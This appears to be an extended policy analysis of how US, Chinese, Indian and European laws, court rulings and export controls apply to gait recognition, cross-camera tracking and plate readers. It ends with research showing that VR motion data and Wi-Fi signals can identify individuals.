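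### American laws for companies

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires companies to get written consent before they collect a "biometric identifier". People can sue for at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. But the Act defines an identifier as "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". The list omits gait and has no words such as "for example" that would let a judge add it. The definition also excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour, which make up much of what an attribute search uses.

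The legislators explained that people can replace a stolen social security number but not a part of their body. That reason applies fairly well to gait, since people cannot easily change their walk or the length of their legs. The list instead reflects the products of the time, such as the finger scanners in grocery stores and school cafeterias that the Act mentions.

Texas has nearly the same closed list, which applies to identifiers that someone captures for a commercial purpose. A 2017 Washington law is more open-ended because it covers "unique biological patterns", but it excludes video and any data generated from video, which rules out most gait recognition.

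California's definition of biometric information, which the compliance company Prighter reproduces, covers physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics that someone uses, or intends to use, "to establish individual identity". Its examples include "gait patterns or rhythms". The characteristics can count "singly or in combination" with other identifying data. This matters for cross-camera tracking, because a person's build does not identify them by itself but may do so together with a place and a time. The law firm BCLP notes that health-data laws in Nevada and Washington also name gait, although Washington's does not define it.

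In 2023, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya's *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act* set out a still broader definition of biometric information for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. The definition includes "characteristic movements or gestures (e.g., gait or typing pattern)", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *FTC Signals Greater Scrutiny of Biometric Information and Technologies*, and descriptions of an identifiable person's body. The statement is not binding law, according to the National Law Review, and Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya have since left the commission. The statement could still matter to vendors such as Veritone, which advertises Track as free of biometric data. Body size is biometric under the FTC's definition, so a regulator could ask whether the advertising misleads customers.

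These rules do little to restrict police searches. The Illinois Act exempts state and local agencies and their contractors, so it would not restrict Flock's work for a police force even if it covered gait. California's law applies to businesses, and Washington's health-data law exempts agencies and the companies that process data for them. Since January 2026, Texas's AI law has restricted public bodies' use of AI to identify people from biometric data, but only where gathering the data would infringe a right the person already has. The law therefore adds little unless the Constitution or another law protects people from the search.

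### Police limits that name the face

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance defines face recognition as an automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify someone "based on an individual's face". Maine's 2021 law also covers capturing information about a person, but only from the physical characteristics of the face. A Track search for a man in a red coat falls outside both definitions because it does not analyse his face.

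Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* calls body size a grey area, but the San Francisco and Maine definitions do not depend on whether a trait is biometric. Gait is plainly biometric, yet gait recognition also falls outside both definitions.

Massachusetts law comes closer to covering bodies. Its definition of facial recognition includes characteristics of the "face, head or body", but it excludes the use of search terms to sort images in a database, which is roughly what an attribute search does. The state's main restriction on police applies only to searches that start with an image of an unidentified person's face. Police could therefore reach different views on whether the law covers gait, depending on whether they relied on its title, its definition or its restriction.

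The same San Francisco ordinance also requires city departments to get approval for any "surveillance technology", and its examples include gait-recognition software and number-plate readers. The general definition covers tools that process visual or location information linked to individuals, so it should include Track. But in 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it.

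From 2020 to the end of 2022, California banned police statewide from using biometric surveillance with body cameras. The ban's definition included behavioural characteristics that could establish identity, so it would have stopped an officer's camera from recognising people by their walk. The state's consumer privacy law does not replace the ban because it does not bind the police.

| Rule | Does it cover gait? | Whom it binds |
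|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric law | No | Companies, except when they work for state or local government |
| Texas biometric law | No | Anyone who captures identifiers for a commercial purpose |
| Washington health-data law | Yes | Companies, except when they process data for government |
| California consumer privacy law | Yes | Businesses |
| FTC policy statement | Yes | Nobody directly, but it guides action against companies |
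| Maine facial recognition law | No | Police and other public bodies |
| San Francisco face recognition ban | No | City departments, including police |
| San Francisco approval rule | Yes | City departments, including police |

A rule may also fail to cover a search because someone outside the police force concerned carries it out. In 2022 New Orleans limited police use of face recognition to certain violent crimes and required trained examiners to oversee it. The Marshall Project reports that officers then received live alerts from a non-profit group, which ran face recognition on 200 cameras that residents and businesses had installed. Police in San Francisco and Austin asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The same methods would work for gait, so adding "gait" to a face recognition law would not prevent this if the law restricted only searches by the force's own officers.

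### When tracking becomes a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Judges ask whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. This test is not limited to particular identifiers, so it can apply to a face, a walk or a number plate.

Filming someone's walk on one street is probably not a search. The US Supreme Court reasoned in 1973 that people cannot expect to keep their face or the sound of their voice secret, and a walk is just as public. Police would probably not need a warrant to compare a burglar's walk with recordings they already held lawfully.

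Tracking someone's movements for days can be a search, even when many of those movements take place in public. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained phone-company records that logged a robbery suspect's location 101 times a day on average. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* correctly notes that the ruling left conventional cameras alone. It also argues that the ruling concerned 127 days of records, but the Court made clear in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that the *Carpenter* holding applied to as little as seven days of records.

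The closest precedent for cross-camera tracking is a 2021 ruling on aerial surveillance of Baltimore. Aeroplanes had filmed about 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day, and the programme kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared only as a blurred dot. A narrow majority of the federal appeals court for the region held that the police needed a warrant to look through the images, because they could follow a dot and use other information to work out who it was (summarised in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026). By that reasoning, software that follows an unnamed woman in a grey coat is not exempt from the warrant requirement just because it ignores her face.

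Plate readers have been harder to challenge. In the Norfolk case, two drivers objected to the city's 176 Flock cameras, which had photographed their cars two to three times a day on average. The judge ruled against them in January 2026 because the cameras, grouped in 75 clusters, covered too little of the road network to reconstruct the whole of anyone's movements. He accepted that a denser network might lead to a different ruling.

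Five months later, the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained two hours of Google location data, which could locate a phone to within 20 metres about every two minutes. The government argued that obtaining so short a record was not a search. The majority disagreed, because even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. More fundamentally, it held that when the Fourth Amendment protects something, the protection does not depend on how much the police learn or how revealing it is.

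In October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, relied on *Chatrie* to throw out evidence from a Flock search, holding that the deputy who ran it had needed a warrant. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) describes how the deputy looked up Melisa Kyle's car, which had California plates, and found about 50 sightings in several states over a month. He later found a large quantity of methamphetamine in the car. According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), he had entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the Flock search.

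| Ruling | What the police had | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | Phone locations, about 101 a day, for at least a week | Yes |
| Baltimore, 2021 | Aerial images of most of the city, kept for 45 days | Yes |
| Norfolk, January 2026 | Plate photographs, 2–3 a day per driver, kept for 21 days | No |
| *Chatrie*, June 2026 | Phone locations every two minutes or so, for two hours | Yes |
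| *Kyle*, October 2026 | About 50 plate sightings over a month | Yes |

The amount of data does not explain why the Norfolk and Oklahoma cases ended differently. At two to three photographs a day, Norfolk's cameras would record 42 to 63 sightings of each driver over 21 days, about as many as in Kyle's case. But the Norfolk police had never looked up the two drivers, while the Oklahoma deputy had searched for Kyle across state lines. The Norfolk judge also ruled before *Chatrie* weakened the argument that a small amount of location data deserves no protection.

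*Chatrie* did not settle the matter for cameras, because it concerned phones, which go into homes and doctors' offices with their owners. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that in November 2026 an Alabama federal judge, Bill Lewis, rejected Hill's reasoning and held that Flock provides only a "snapshot" of a car on a public road. The day after Hill ruled, a California judge had dismissed a challenge under the state constitution to San Jose's plate readers. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, sees the recent decisions as a sign that warrantless Flock searches are unconstitutional. That is a reasonable prediction from *Chatrie*, but most rulings still favour the police.

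The next important decision may come in the Norfolk drivers' appeal, because the same court decided the Baltimore case. The privacy group EPIC (2026) has told the court that police can combine plate records with other data to infer who people are. The same argument would apply to anonymous sightings of pedestrians.

Cross-camera tracking of people seems easier to challenge than plate reading in one respect, because it follows the person instead of the car and can show which clinic or church someone enters on foot. But it also seems harder to challenge because a few hundred street cameras leave gaps, and a judge could call each sighting a snapshot, as Lewis did. If police add footage from doorbells, shops and body cameras, the gaps shrink and the case for requiring a warrant grows stronger. Showing that the software ran on everyone in the footage would also help a defendant, since both *Carpenter*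 and *Chatrie* stress that police could look back at people they had not suspected at the time.

The Constitution may still apply when a government uses a private company for surveillance. AEI's *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning* argues that Flock acts for the state when it works under contract to a city and uses public property for its cameras. The argument is weaker for a volunteer network like the one in New Orleans, which sends alerts to police but is not their contractor.

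Winning the argument may not help the defendant either, because courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a defective warrant. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says this exception will probably apply to Okello Chatrie, the defendant in the case. The Fourth Amendment also doesn't require a tracking system to be accurate. Legislatures can directly require retention limits, audits and accuracy tests. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that did some of this. Under it, Norfolk's police cut the normal storage period for license plate data from 30 days to 21 and share the data only with agencies in the state.

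### China's general law and its rules for faces

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, classes both biometric data and a person's whereabouts as sensitive. Organisations may process sensitive data only if they have a specific purpose and sufficient need, and they must protect it strictly. The law does not mention gait, but a 2024 guide from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists it as biometric information. On paper, the law therefore covers both gait recognition and the location records used in movement-pattern search. European law does not treat location records as a special category.

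Under a separate rule in the law, cameras and identification equipment in public places must be necessary for public security and have prominent signs, and operators may not use the data for any other purpose without separate consent. This restricts a shopping centre that wants to recognise customers by their walk, but it restricts the police much less because public security is their job. State bodies must stay within their legal powers and collect no more than their duties require, but they need not notify people if doing so would impede their work. If they break the rules, the remedy is mainly an order from a higher authority or a data protection department.

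The law requires organisations to keep personal data for the shortest time necessary unless another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. Police plans could still conflict with this rule, because the draft Beijing standard recommends keeping gait features permanently, and a technical standard is neither a law nor an administrative regulation. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce the limit against the city's police.

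China's measures on facial recognition, which took effect in June 2025, prohibit face recognition equipment inside hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets. They also forbid an organisation from making face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method would serve the same purpose. An organisation that stores the facial data of 100,000 people must register with the authorities within 30 working days.

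None of these duties applies to gait, because the measures cover only facial information. A company with gait templates of 100,000 shoppers would still need a lawful basis under the general law, but it would not have to register under the measures, so regulators would be less likely to learn of the database. China's 2022 standard for gait data is only a recommendation.

### India's power to record behaviour

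India's Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 replaced a colonial law from 1920 that covered little more than photographs, fingerprints and footprints. The new Act lets police and prison officers take "measurements", which include iris scans, biological samples and "behavioural attributes including signatures, handwriting". The Act doesn't mention gait, but it probably allows officers to record how someone walks, because walking is behaviour and the word "including" leaves the list open. A defendant could still argue that "behavioural attributes" covers only things like handwriting, which a person produces as a sample.

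The power extends to people arrested for any offence, although some of them can refuse to give biological samples. A magistrate can also order anyone to give measurements if this would help an investigation. The National Crime Records Bureau, a central government agency, may keep the records for 75 years. Unless a court orders otherwise, it must destroy the records of anyone with no previous conviction who is released without trial or acquitted, once all appeals are over.

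The Act could give police a gallery of gaits linked to names, which they usually lack, but it does not set rules for searching street footage against that gallery. In a case like the one in Nagpur, where police say a man's walk helped them find him, the Act would govern what officers recorded after the arrest but not how they had compared walks beforehand.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 covers any digital data about an identifiable person, whether it comes from a face, a coat or a car. But it has no special category for biometric data, and it exempts the investigation of offences from most of its duties, though not from the duty to keep data secure. The central government can also exempt whole agencies on grounds that include state security and public order. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, most duties start only in May 2027.

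Someone could still challenge a citywide gait search under the Indian constitution. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017 and held that any intrusion needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. The challenger could argue that the search has no basis in law, because neither Act authorises it.

### Faces or functions

Legislators have good reasons to write rules only about faces. Officers, vendors and judges can all understand a ban on software that recognises faces. There is also clear evidence that face recognition causes harm, since American police have arrested several innocent people after false matches, including Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020. No comparable set of wrongful arrests is known for automated gait recognition, and the gait comparison in the pipe-bomb case came from a media outlet's investigation.

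Broad definitions also have drawbacks. The FTC's definition of biometric information includes ordinary photographs and videos. A ban on police use of biometric information under that definition would stop detectives from watching CCTV. Courts and police would then have to invent exceptions, which would make the law less predictable.

But rules about faces encourage police to switch to tools that do the same job without using faces, and Veritone has promoted Track as such a tool. Waiting for evidence of harm also favours tools that police don't have to disclose, because mistakes made with them may never be discovered.

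Laws that define a technology by what it does can also leave gaps. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2020 and never passed, covered recognition at a distance by gait or another "immutable characteristic". Clothes are not immutable, so the bill might not have covered a search for someone in a red coat. A law on software that links sightings of the same person or vehicle across places would cover searches by clothing, gait or number plate, while still letting detectives watch a video. Legislators would have to decide how many places or hours the software must cover before the law applies, and *Chatrie* shows how hard it is to defend a minimum number of hours.

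San Francisco's ordinance bans face recognition by name and requires approval for a much wider class of surveillance tools. It applies the strictest rule to the technology with the best-documented harms and makes the police disclose the other tools. Proposition E weakened the approval requirement by letting officers use a tool before the public has seen a policy for it.

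## Whether export controls reach gait and movement recognition

Export controls limit what companies may sell abroad, so they can keep a surveillance product from a foreign police force even if that country's law would let the force use it. American export rules do not name gait recognition. In 2024 the US government proposed controls on facial recognition but not on gait, and it has apparently dropped the plan. European rules may cover some gait software, but only if its developers designed it mainly for covert surveillance and the buyer is likely to use it for repression or serious abuses.

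### Controls on products, uses and buyers

A government can require an export licence because of the product, its expected use, or its buyer. Product controls work through a list. A listed product needs a licence for certain countries regardless of its use or buyer, according to Akin's *Significant New U.S. Person and Other Export Controls Proposed*, a law firm's analysis of the American rules. An end-use control applies when someone expects a harmful use, such as hunting down protesters. An end-user control applies to particular buyers, such as the police of a country under an arms embargo.

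Suppose a company makes software that compares a walk in street footage with the walks of 100,000 named people, and a foreign police force wants to buy it. A list control covers the sale only if its wording includes gait recognition. An end-use control depends on what the exporter can find out about the force's plans, which may change after delivery. An end-user control avoids both difficulties, but the force can try to buy through a reseller.

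### The American list before 2024

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List. Products that fall under BIS rules but are not on the list are labelled "EAR99", as eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* explains. Companies can export most EAR99 products to most countries without a licence.

The list has long included some police equipment. Entry 3A981, as reproduced in Base's *ECCN 3A981*, covers lie detectors, fingerprint analysers and "automated fingerprint and identification retrieval systems". BIS's *Fingerprint Analysis Equipment* explains that the entry is meant for systems that search fingerprint databases, even though "identification retrieval systems" could be read literally to include gait searches.

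BIS also asked in July 2020 whether it should add gait to the control list, which it would hardly have done if it thought gait was already covered. Mayer Brown's *BIS Considering New Export Restrictions on Facial Recognition Devices* (2020) reports that fingerprints and voice prints were the only biometric technologies on the list at the time. Gait-matching software is therefore probably EAR99.

It could still be on the list for an unrelated reason, most likely because it encrypts data. American rules let companies export much commercial encryption without an individual licence, so this would not necessarily delay a sale.

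In its 2020 notice, BIS described two ways to extend the list. It could review other biometric methods one at a time, such as those based on irises, veins, earlobes, gait and heartbeats, or it could cover every biometric system that identifies people without their cooperation and perhaps without their knowledge. Gait recognition from street cameras closely fits the second description.

### The 2024 proposals

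BIS chose neither option. In July 2024 it proposed adding only facial recognition, in a document that appears as the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024). The proposal had three parts:

- Entry 3A981 would include "facial recognition systems".
- Entry 3D980 would include software specially designed to analyse and match "voice, fingerprints, or facial features for facial recognition".
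- Entry 3E980 would cover the related technology, meaning the know-how for making or using such systems.

BIS said it was targeting systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. The proposed entries did not contain that phrase, but they excluded software that only detects people or that unlocks a phone or a door. Exporters would have needed a licence for most of the world. Mayer Brown lists certain European countries, Canada, Australia and New Zealand among the exceptions to crime-control licensing.

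Software that matches gait or tracks people by their clothes would not have been on the list, since it does not analyse faces, fingerprints or voices. A combined system like FarSight would probably have needed a licence because of its face component. Its maker could have tried to avoid this by selling the gait and body components as a separate product.

In the same document, BIS proposed a control on "foreign-security end users". The definition included police at every level of government, prisons, forensic laboratories and private contractors that carry out monitoring or detention for them. It excluded fire, ambulance and rescue services. BIS would have decided each application individually, with a presumption of refusal if the sale posed an unacceptable risk of human rights abuses.

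The end-user control had two large gaps. First, it applied only to products already on the Commerce Control List, which left out gait. A company could therefore have sold EAR99 gait software to a Chinese police force without a licence, unless BIS had specifically notified the company that it needed one.

Second, the proposed control covered only countries under a US arms embargo or general embargo, and those the US considers sponsors of terrorism. This included China but not Kyrgyzstan. In Committee to Protect Journalists (2024), ten civil society groups objected that a Kyrgyz police command centre was expanding its use of facial recognition while the country had agreed to share data with Russia that could help identify draft evaders and anti-war activists. Arms embargoes also change for reasons unrelated to policing. Cambodia left the US list of embargoed countries between November 2025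 and February 2026, so the proposed control would have stopped applying to its police.

A further proposal would have required Americans to get a licence to support foreign police bodies that BIS had specially marked on its list of restricted buyers. This could have covered an American engineer who helped such a body install Chinese gait software, even if nothing in the software came from the United States.

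### What became of the proposals

Neither the facial recognition listing nor the police control seems to have survived. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the Commerce Department's 2025 agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that a proposed rule to add and remove crime-control items was withdrawn. The summary gives no rule number, so matching it to the facial recognition proposal is an inference, though a strong one. The firm's earlier *In-Transit Shipments, Import Restrictions, Export Controls Among New Rules on DOC Docket* described a rule in nearly the same words and gave its expected date as July 2024, the month the proposal appeared.

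The official rules support this reading. The police control would have become section 744.25, but as of 6 August 2026 that part of the rules ended at section 744.23, according to eCFR's *Title 15*. The department's 2026 agenda, as reported in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, mentions neither facial recognition nor crime-control items.

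A companion proposal on foreign military and intelligence bodies is still on that agenda. Its 2024 version defined intelligence bodies to include government "surveillance" organisations, so it could affect a security service that wanted gait recognition. It would probably not cover an ordinary detective force. The agenda also includes a rule on surveillance systems for telecommunications networks, but the department does not expect to act on it within a year, and those systems are used to monitor communications rather than physical movement.

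BIS has not announced why it dropped the crime-control rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how the bureau abandoned or suspended several restrictions during the same period. The review also reports tougher enforcement, mostly over chips and high-performance computing.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which companies may not send American products without a licence. An entry usually covers every product under US export law, including EAR99 products. It can already stop a sale of gait software, because it applies to a named buyer and does not depend on a definition of the technology. US embargoes on whole countries, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, can do the same.

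In October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. They included police bodies in the region and eight technology companies, among them the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face recognition developers SenseTime and Megvii. An American company would need a licence to sell gait-matching software to one of those police bodies, but not, under this rule, to a Chinese police force that isn't on the list.

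By July 2024, BIS had added 103 organisations for human rights reasons. It added another 143 organisations in 2025, on various grounds, and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier.

Watrix was not among the eight companies listed in 2019. The list has grown a lot since then, so an exporter would have to check the current version for both the Jiangsu company and its Beijing parent. BIS has traditionally applied the restrictions only to the organisations it names. In September 2025 it extended them to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, but it soon suspended the change during trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026 unless the talks led to another delay.

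Listing Watrix would limit the chips, development software and other products it could buy from American suppliers. It would not stop Watrix from selling gait recognition to anyone. Gait networks are small by the standards of modern AI, so a shortage of advanced chips would probably slow a company like Watrix less than it would slow a developer of large language models.

### The European definition of cyber-surveillance

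The EU's main export law, Regulation 2021/821, defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use products (those with both civil and military uses) "specially designed" for covertly watching people through data from information and telecommunication systems. The regulation lists some of these products in Annex I. Article 5 also covers unlisted products, depending on their use.

Under Article 5, a company needs permission to export a product if its national authority tells it that the product is or may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the company itself becomes aware that the product is intended for such uses, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require permission. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain that awareness means positive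 knowledge, and that a theoretical risk is not enough. But a company may not avoid knowledge by failing to look, and must examine the product, the buyer and the country before the sale.

The guidelines discuss facial and emotion recognition, location tracking and video surveillance but not gait, although they describe their list of examples as incomplete. Whether gait-matching software qualifies depends on three parts of the definition.

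The guidelines exclude cameras that film people in public, on the grounds that cameras do not collect data from information or telecommunication systems. But the guidelines include some software that analyses camera images stored in such systems. Gait software that searches recordings on a police server should therefore meet the condition on the source of the data.

It is less clear whether the controls cover live gait recognition. The guidelines define telecommunication systems to include those that transmit images by wire or radio, as a modern CCTV network does. This definition is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of cameras. The Council partly resolves this by stating that cameras combined with AI could qualify as a complete system, even though cameras alone do not. A company that installs a whole network might therefore need permission even if a company that supplies only the cameras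 would not.

**Covertness.** Surveillance is covert if people cannot reasonably expect it. Equipment in a public place can meet this test if its operator processes the data for purposes people do not know about. There is a good argument that gait recognition is covert, because a passer-by who sees a CCTV sign expects to be recorded, but not to have their walk compared with 100,000 others. The argument would be weaker if the police put up signs announcing gait recognition.

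A product meets the **special design** requirement only if its developers designed it mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. Most of the uncertainty is about this requirement. A company that advertises software for identifying suspects from 50 metres without their knowledge would find it hard to deny that purpose, and the guidelines treat such marketing as a warning sign. A company that developed a gait model for hospitals or office doors could reasonably argue that covert surveillance was not its main purpose, even if the model works just as well on street footage.

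The same questions apply to cross-camera tracking. A tool that police use to find one person's appearances in stored footage resembles covert surveillance at least as much as a gait search does. The definition does not require biometric data, so a vendor would gain little here by showing that its product matches only coats and bags.

Movement-pattern search could also qualify. The guidelines describe location tracking, including through systems in cars, as having potential for mass surveillance. They exclude the surveillance of objects "as such", so a vendor might argue that its product only follows vehicles. That argument is weak if the vendor sells the product to police as a way to find drivers, and weaker still if the product links number plates to names and relatives.

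Even a product that meets the full definition needs permission only if it is intended for misuse. A sale to a police force that uses gait searches in murder inquiries under judicial supervision would normally go ahead. If the buyer has a record of arresting demonstrators, the sale should prompt questions, but the exporter might still lack positive knowledge of how the force will use the product. National authorities make these judgements and could reach different answers about similar sales.

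### The Wassenaar list

Many national control lists draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on common lists of military and dual-use products. The EU copies the decisions of Wassenaar and similar groups into Annex I. In October 2024 the surveillance products in Annex I were tools for intercepting phone calls, monitoring internet traffic, breaking into devices, analysing communications, defeating encryption and extracting data from seized devices. None of these tools recognises people by their bodies.

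The choice of which surveillance tools to control reflects past scandals. The Council's guidelines trace the 2012 control on phone interception tools to the Libyan regime's use of them. No comparable case has drawn attention to gait recognition. Even facial recognition had no agreed international control in 2024, since BIS described its own proposal to control it as "unilateral".

Adding gait recognition to the Wassenaar list would be difficult because members decide by consensus and Russia is a member. EU governments can instead agree among themselves to require permission to export particular unlisted cyber-surveillance products, and publish that decision. Exporters would then know how to treat gait software without a change to Annex I, the EU's control list.

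The table shows how each set of rules applies to the sale of gait-matching software. It omits general US embargoes and controls that apply only because the software uses encryption.

| Rule | Status | Would the sale need permission? |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Control List | In force | Probably not |
| US listing of facial recognition | Apparently withdrawn | No, unless the product also matches faces |
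| US control on foreign police | Not in force in August 2026 | Only if BIS notified the exporter |
| US Entity List | In force | Yes, if the police force is on the list |
| EU list, Annex I | In force | No, on the October 2024 version |
| EU Article 5 | In force | Arguable: depends on the design and the intended use |

### A control on remote biometric identification

The ten groups behind the Committee to Protect Journalists' submission, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, supported the facial recognition listing and proposed that BIS also add "remote biometric identification" to the Commerce Control List. The new entry would cover machine-learning tools that pick one person out of a group by their "eyes, gait, voice, personal appearance, or any other biometric identifier" in a way that enables mass surveillance.

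This would clearly cover gait-matching software. It could also cover some cross-camera tracking, because the groups wrote of tools that "identify or distinguish" a person, and a system can distinguish someone without knowing their name. It is unclear whether clothing counts. "Personal appearance" suggests that it does, but "any other biometric identifier" implies that appearance must be biometric too. The groups also quote a US government definition of biometrics that mentions only physiological characteristics, so to cover gait, a final rule would need a definition that includes behaviour.

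Their evidence is much stronger for faces than for gait. They describe a Moscow teacher whom police detained on a metro platform after cameras matched her face to a picture from an anti-war protest a month earlier. For gait, they say only that a government could compare someone's walk with recordings of people leaving a protest or a religious ceremony. That is technically plausible and might leave no public trace, but it is not a documented abuse.

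BIS had received 22 comments on the 2020 notice, 11 of them in favour of controls on uses and buyers instead of list controls. Exporters argued that surveillance products often have many ordinary uses, and some gave the examples of cars that recognise their owners and airport security. They said that a list broad enough to stop abuse would also restrict harmless sales and hold back American companies, and that technical change would soon make any list obsolete.

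BIS has already dealt with the reasonable worry about breadth in its fingerprint entry, which covers systems that search large databases and leaves out door locks, attendance machines and laptop readers. A gait entry could likewise cover systems that identify people and leave out those that only verify a claimed identity. Clinical gait analysis would be unaffected because it doesn't involve searching a database to identify the patient.

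The distinction is harder to enforce for software. A gait network produces the same embedding of a walk whether the user compares it with one stored walk or with a million. A company could sell the network for unlocking office doors, and the buyer could add the ability to search a database. BIS recommends that makers of fingerprint sensors with several possible uses ask it for an official classification, and developers of gait networks would often need to do the same.

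The exporters' best argument against the 2024 wording is obsolescence, since a list that names faces leaves out gait from the day it takes effect. This is a stronger argument against naming individual body parts than against lists in general. It supports defining systems by what they do, as both the groups' proposal and the broader option in BIS's 2020 notice do.

The exporters' preferred alternative, a control on buyers, must also describe the products it covers, unless it applies to everything. BIS's control on foreign police used the Commerce Control List to define those products, so it would have missed most gait software. A control on all sales to those police forces would cover that software, but it would also require licences for office chairs and printer paper. Combining a control on buyers with a short list of surveillance functions would restrict far less ordinary trade.

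Estimates of the burden on companies differed. In *Proposed Rules Call for Significant Restrictions on Facial Recognition Technologies, Defense Services* (2024), Gibson Dunn expected the full package, including the military and intelligence controls, to require many companies to strengthen their compliance programmes. BIS expected its rule on police and facial recognition to produce fewer than 200 licence applications. Both could be right, because a company has to screen its sales even if it never applies for a licence.

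### Chinese suppliers

American or European controls would have a limited effect on gait recognition because the best-known supplier to police, Watrix, is Chinese. China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. American rules apply to products that are in the United States, originate there, or contain enough American material, and to some foreign products made with American technology. European rules apply to exports from the EU. Software that Watrix writes in Beijing and sells to police in Central Asia would normally fall under neither.

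American export controls can sometimes cover goods made abroad. In June 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million on the German company Bosch, whose subsidiaries had supplied German-made sensors and software for Huawei without American licences. The factories had used equipment that was itself a product of American technology. But the rule in that case restricted sales to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Restricting a Chinese company's sales to foreign police would be a much bigger step, and hard to enforce against a supplier with little business in the United States.

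Foreign developers may also be able to build on published code, which American export rules generally exempt. In 2019, Watrix was looking for partners in countries including the Netherlands and the Czech Republic, where the EU's AI Act now limits police use of live gait recognition regardless of who supplies it. Rules on use work better than export controls in countries that are willing to adopt them.

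A stronger argument for export controls is that they stop American and European companies from contributing to abuses, even if the buyer can go elsewhere. Controls can also deprive a police force of the best product or of the staff who maintain it. No public record shows how much gait software American or European companies export, so it is unknown how much difference controls would make for gait recognition. The ten groups noted that US trade statistics have no clear category even for facial recognition, which is probably counted with other recording media and electrical machines.

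Export controls would matter more for cross-camera tracking, where American companies such as Veritone already sell finished products to police. Neither the 2024 listing nor a narrow reading of "remote biometric identification" would cover a tool that matches only clothes. To control its export, BIS would have to list software that links sightings of the same person across cameras, whatever features it uses.

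## When models and sensors built for other purposes can identify people

Systems that record movement for other purposes often capture enough to identify people. A virtual-reality headset tracks the player's head and hands to draw the right picture, and a Wi-Fi router measures how its signal reaches a laptop so that it can send data faster. Researchers have identified people from both kinds of data, and from data from laser scanners like those on driverless cars. General-purpose models of the human body can also become part of a recognition system, even if their developers made them for hospitals or robots.

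### Virtual-reality headsets

A virtual reality headset and its two hand controllers report their position and orientation 60 to 144 times a second. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this is enough to identify players of Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices flying blocks in time to music. The study used recordings that 55,541 players in more than 40 countries had uploaded with their scores to a public leaderboard.

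After training on five minutes of movement per player, the software correctly identified players in a different session 94.3% of the time from 100 seconds of movement and 73.2% of the time from 10 seconds. It also used the positions of the blocks, so it could compare how different players responded to the same block. Nair and colleagues write that fixed features such as height can be enough to tell people apart in groups of up to about 500, but that a group as large as the one in their study requires differences in how people move.

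The Beat Saber study is much stronger evidence than earlier laboratory studies, which had 16 to 511 participants. Its task was still easier than identifying a stranger, because everyone played the same game and had already supplied labelled recordings. The study does not show that anyone could recognise a player from their walk.

Hiding movement data might not keep virtual reality players anonymous. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) reports identifying players with about 80% accuracy from internet traffic alone. With movement and traffic together, accuracy was above 80% on each of four commercial games and about 98% on two of them.

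### Wi-Fi signals

Modern Wi-Fi routers steer their signal towards each device, a technique called beamforming. To do this, a router needs regular reports from the device on how the signal is arriving, and a person walking through the room changes those reports. Devices send the reports unencrypted, so anyone in range with ordinary Wi-Fi equipment can record them without the network's password.

Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), recorded 197 people from four antenna positions for *BFId*. The participants walked normally, quickly, through a turnstile, with a backpack and with a crate of bottles. Technical faults left usable reports for only 161 of them. A neural network trained on four-fifths of the normal walks identified the person in 99.5% of the remaining normal walks. It was also reliable for the other walking styles, though somewhat less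 so when people walked quickly or used the turnstile.

Todt and colleagues tested whether the network had simply learned the state of the room by giving it recordings of the empty room made between sessions. It matched these to the person recorded just before or after only 2.3% of the time.

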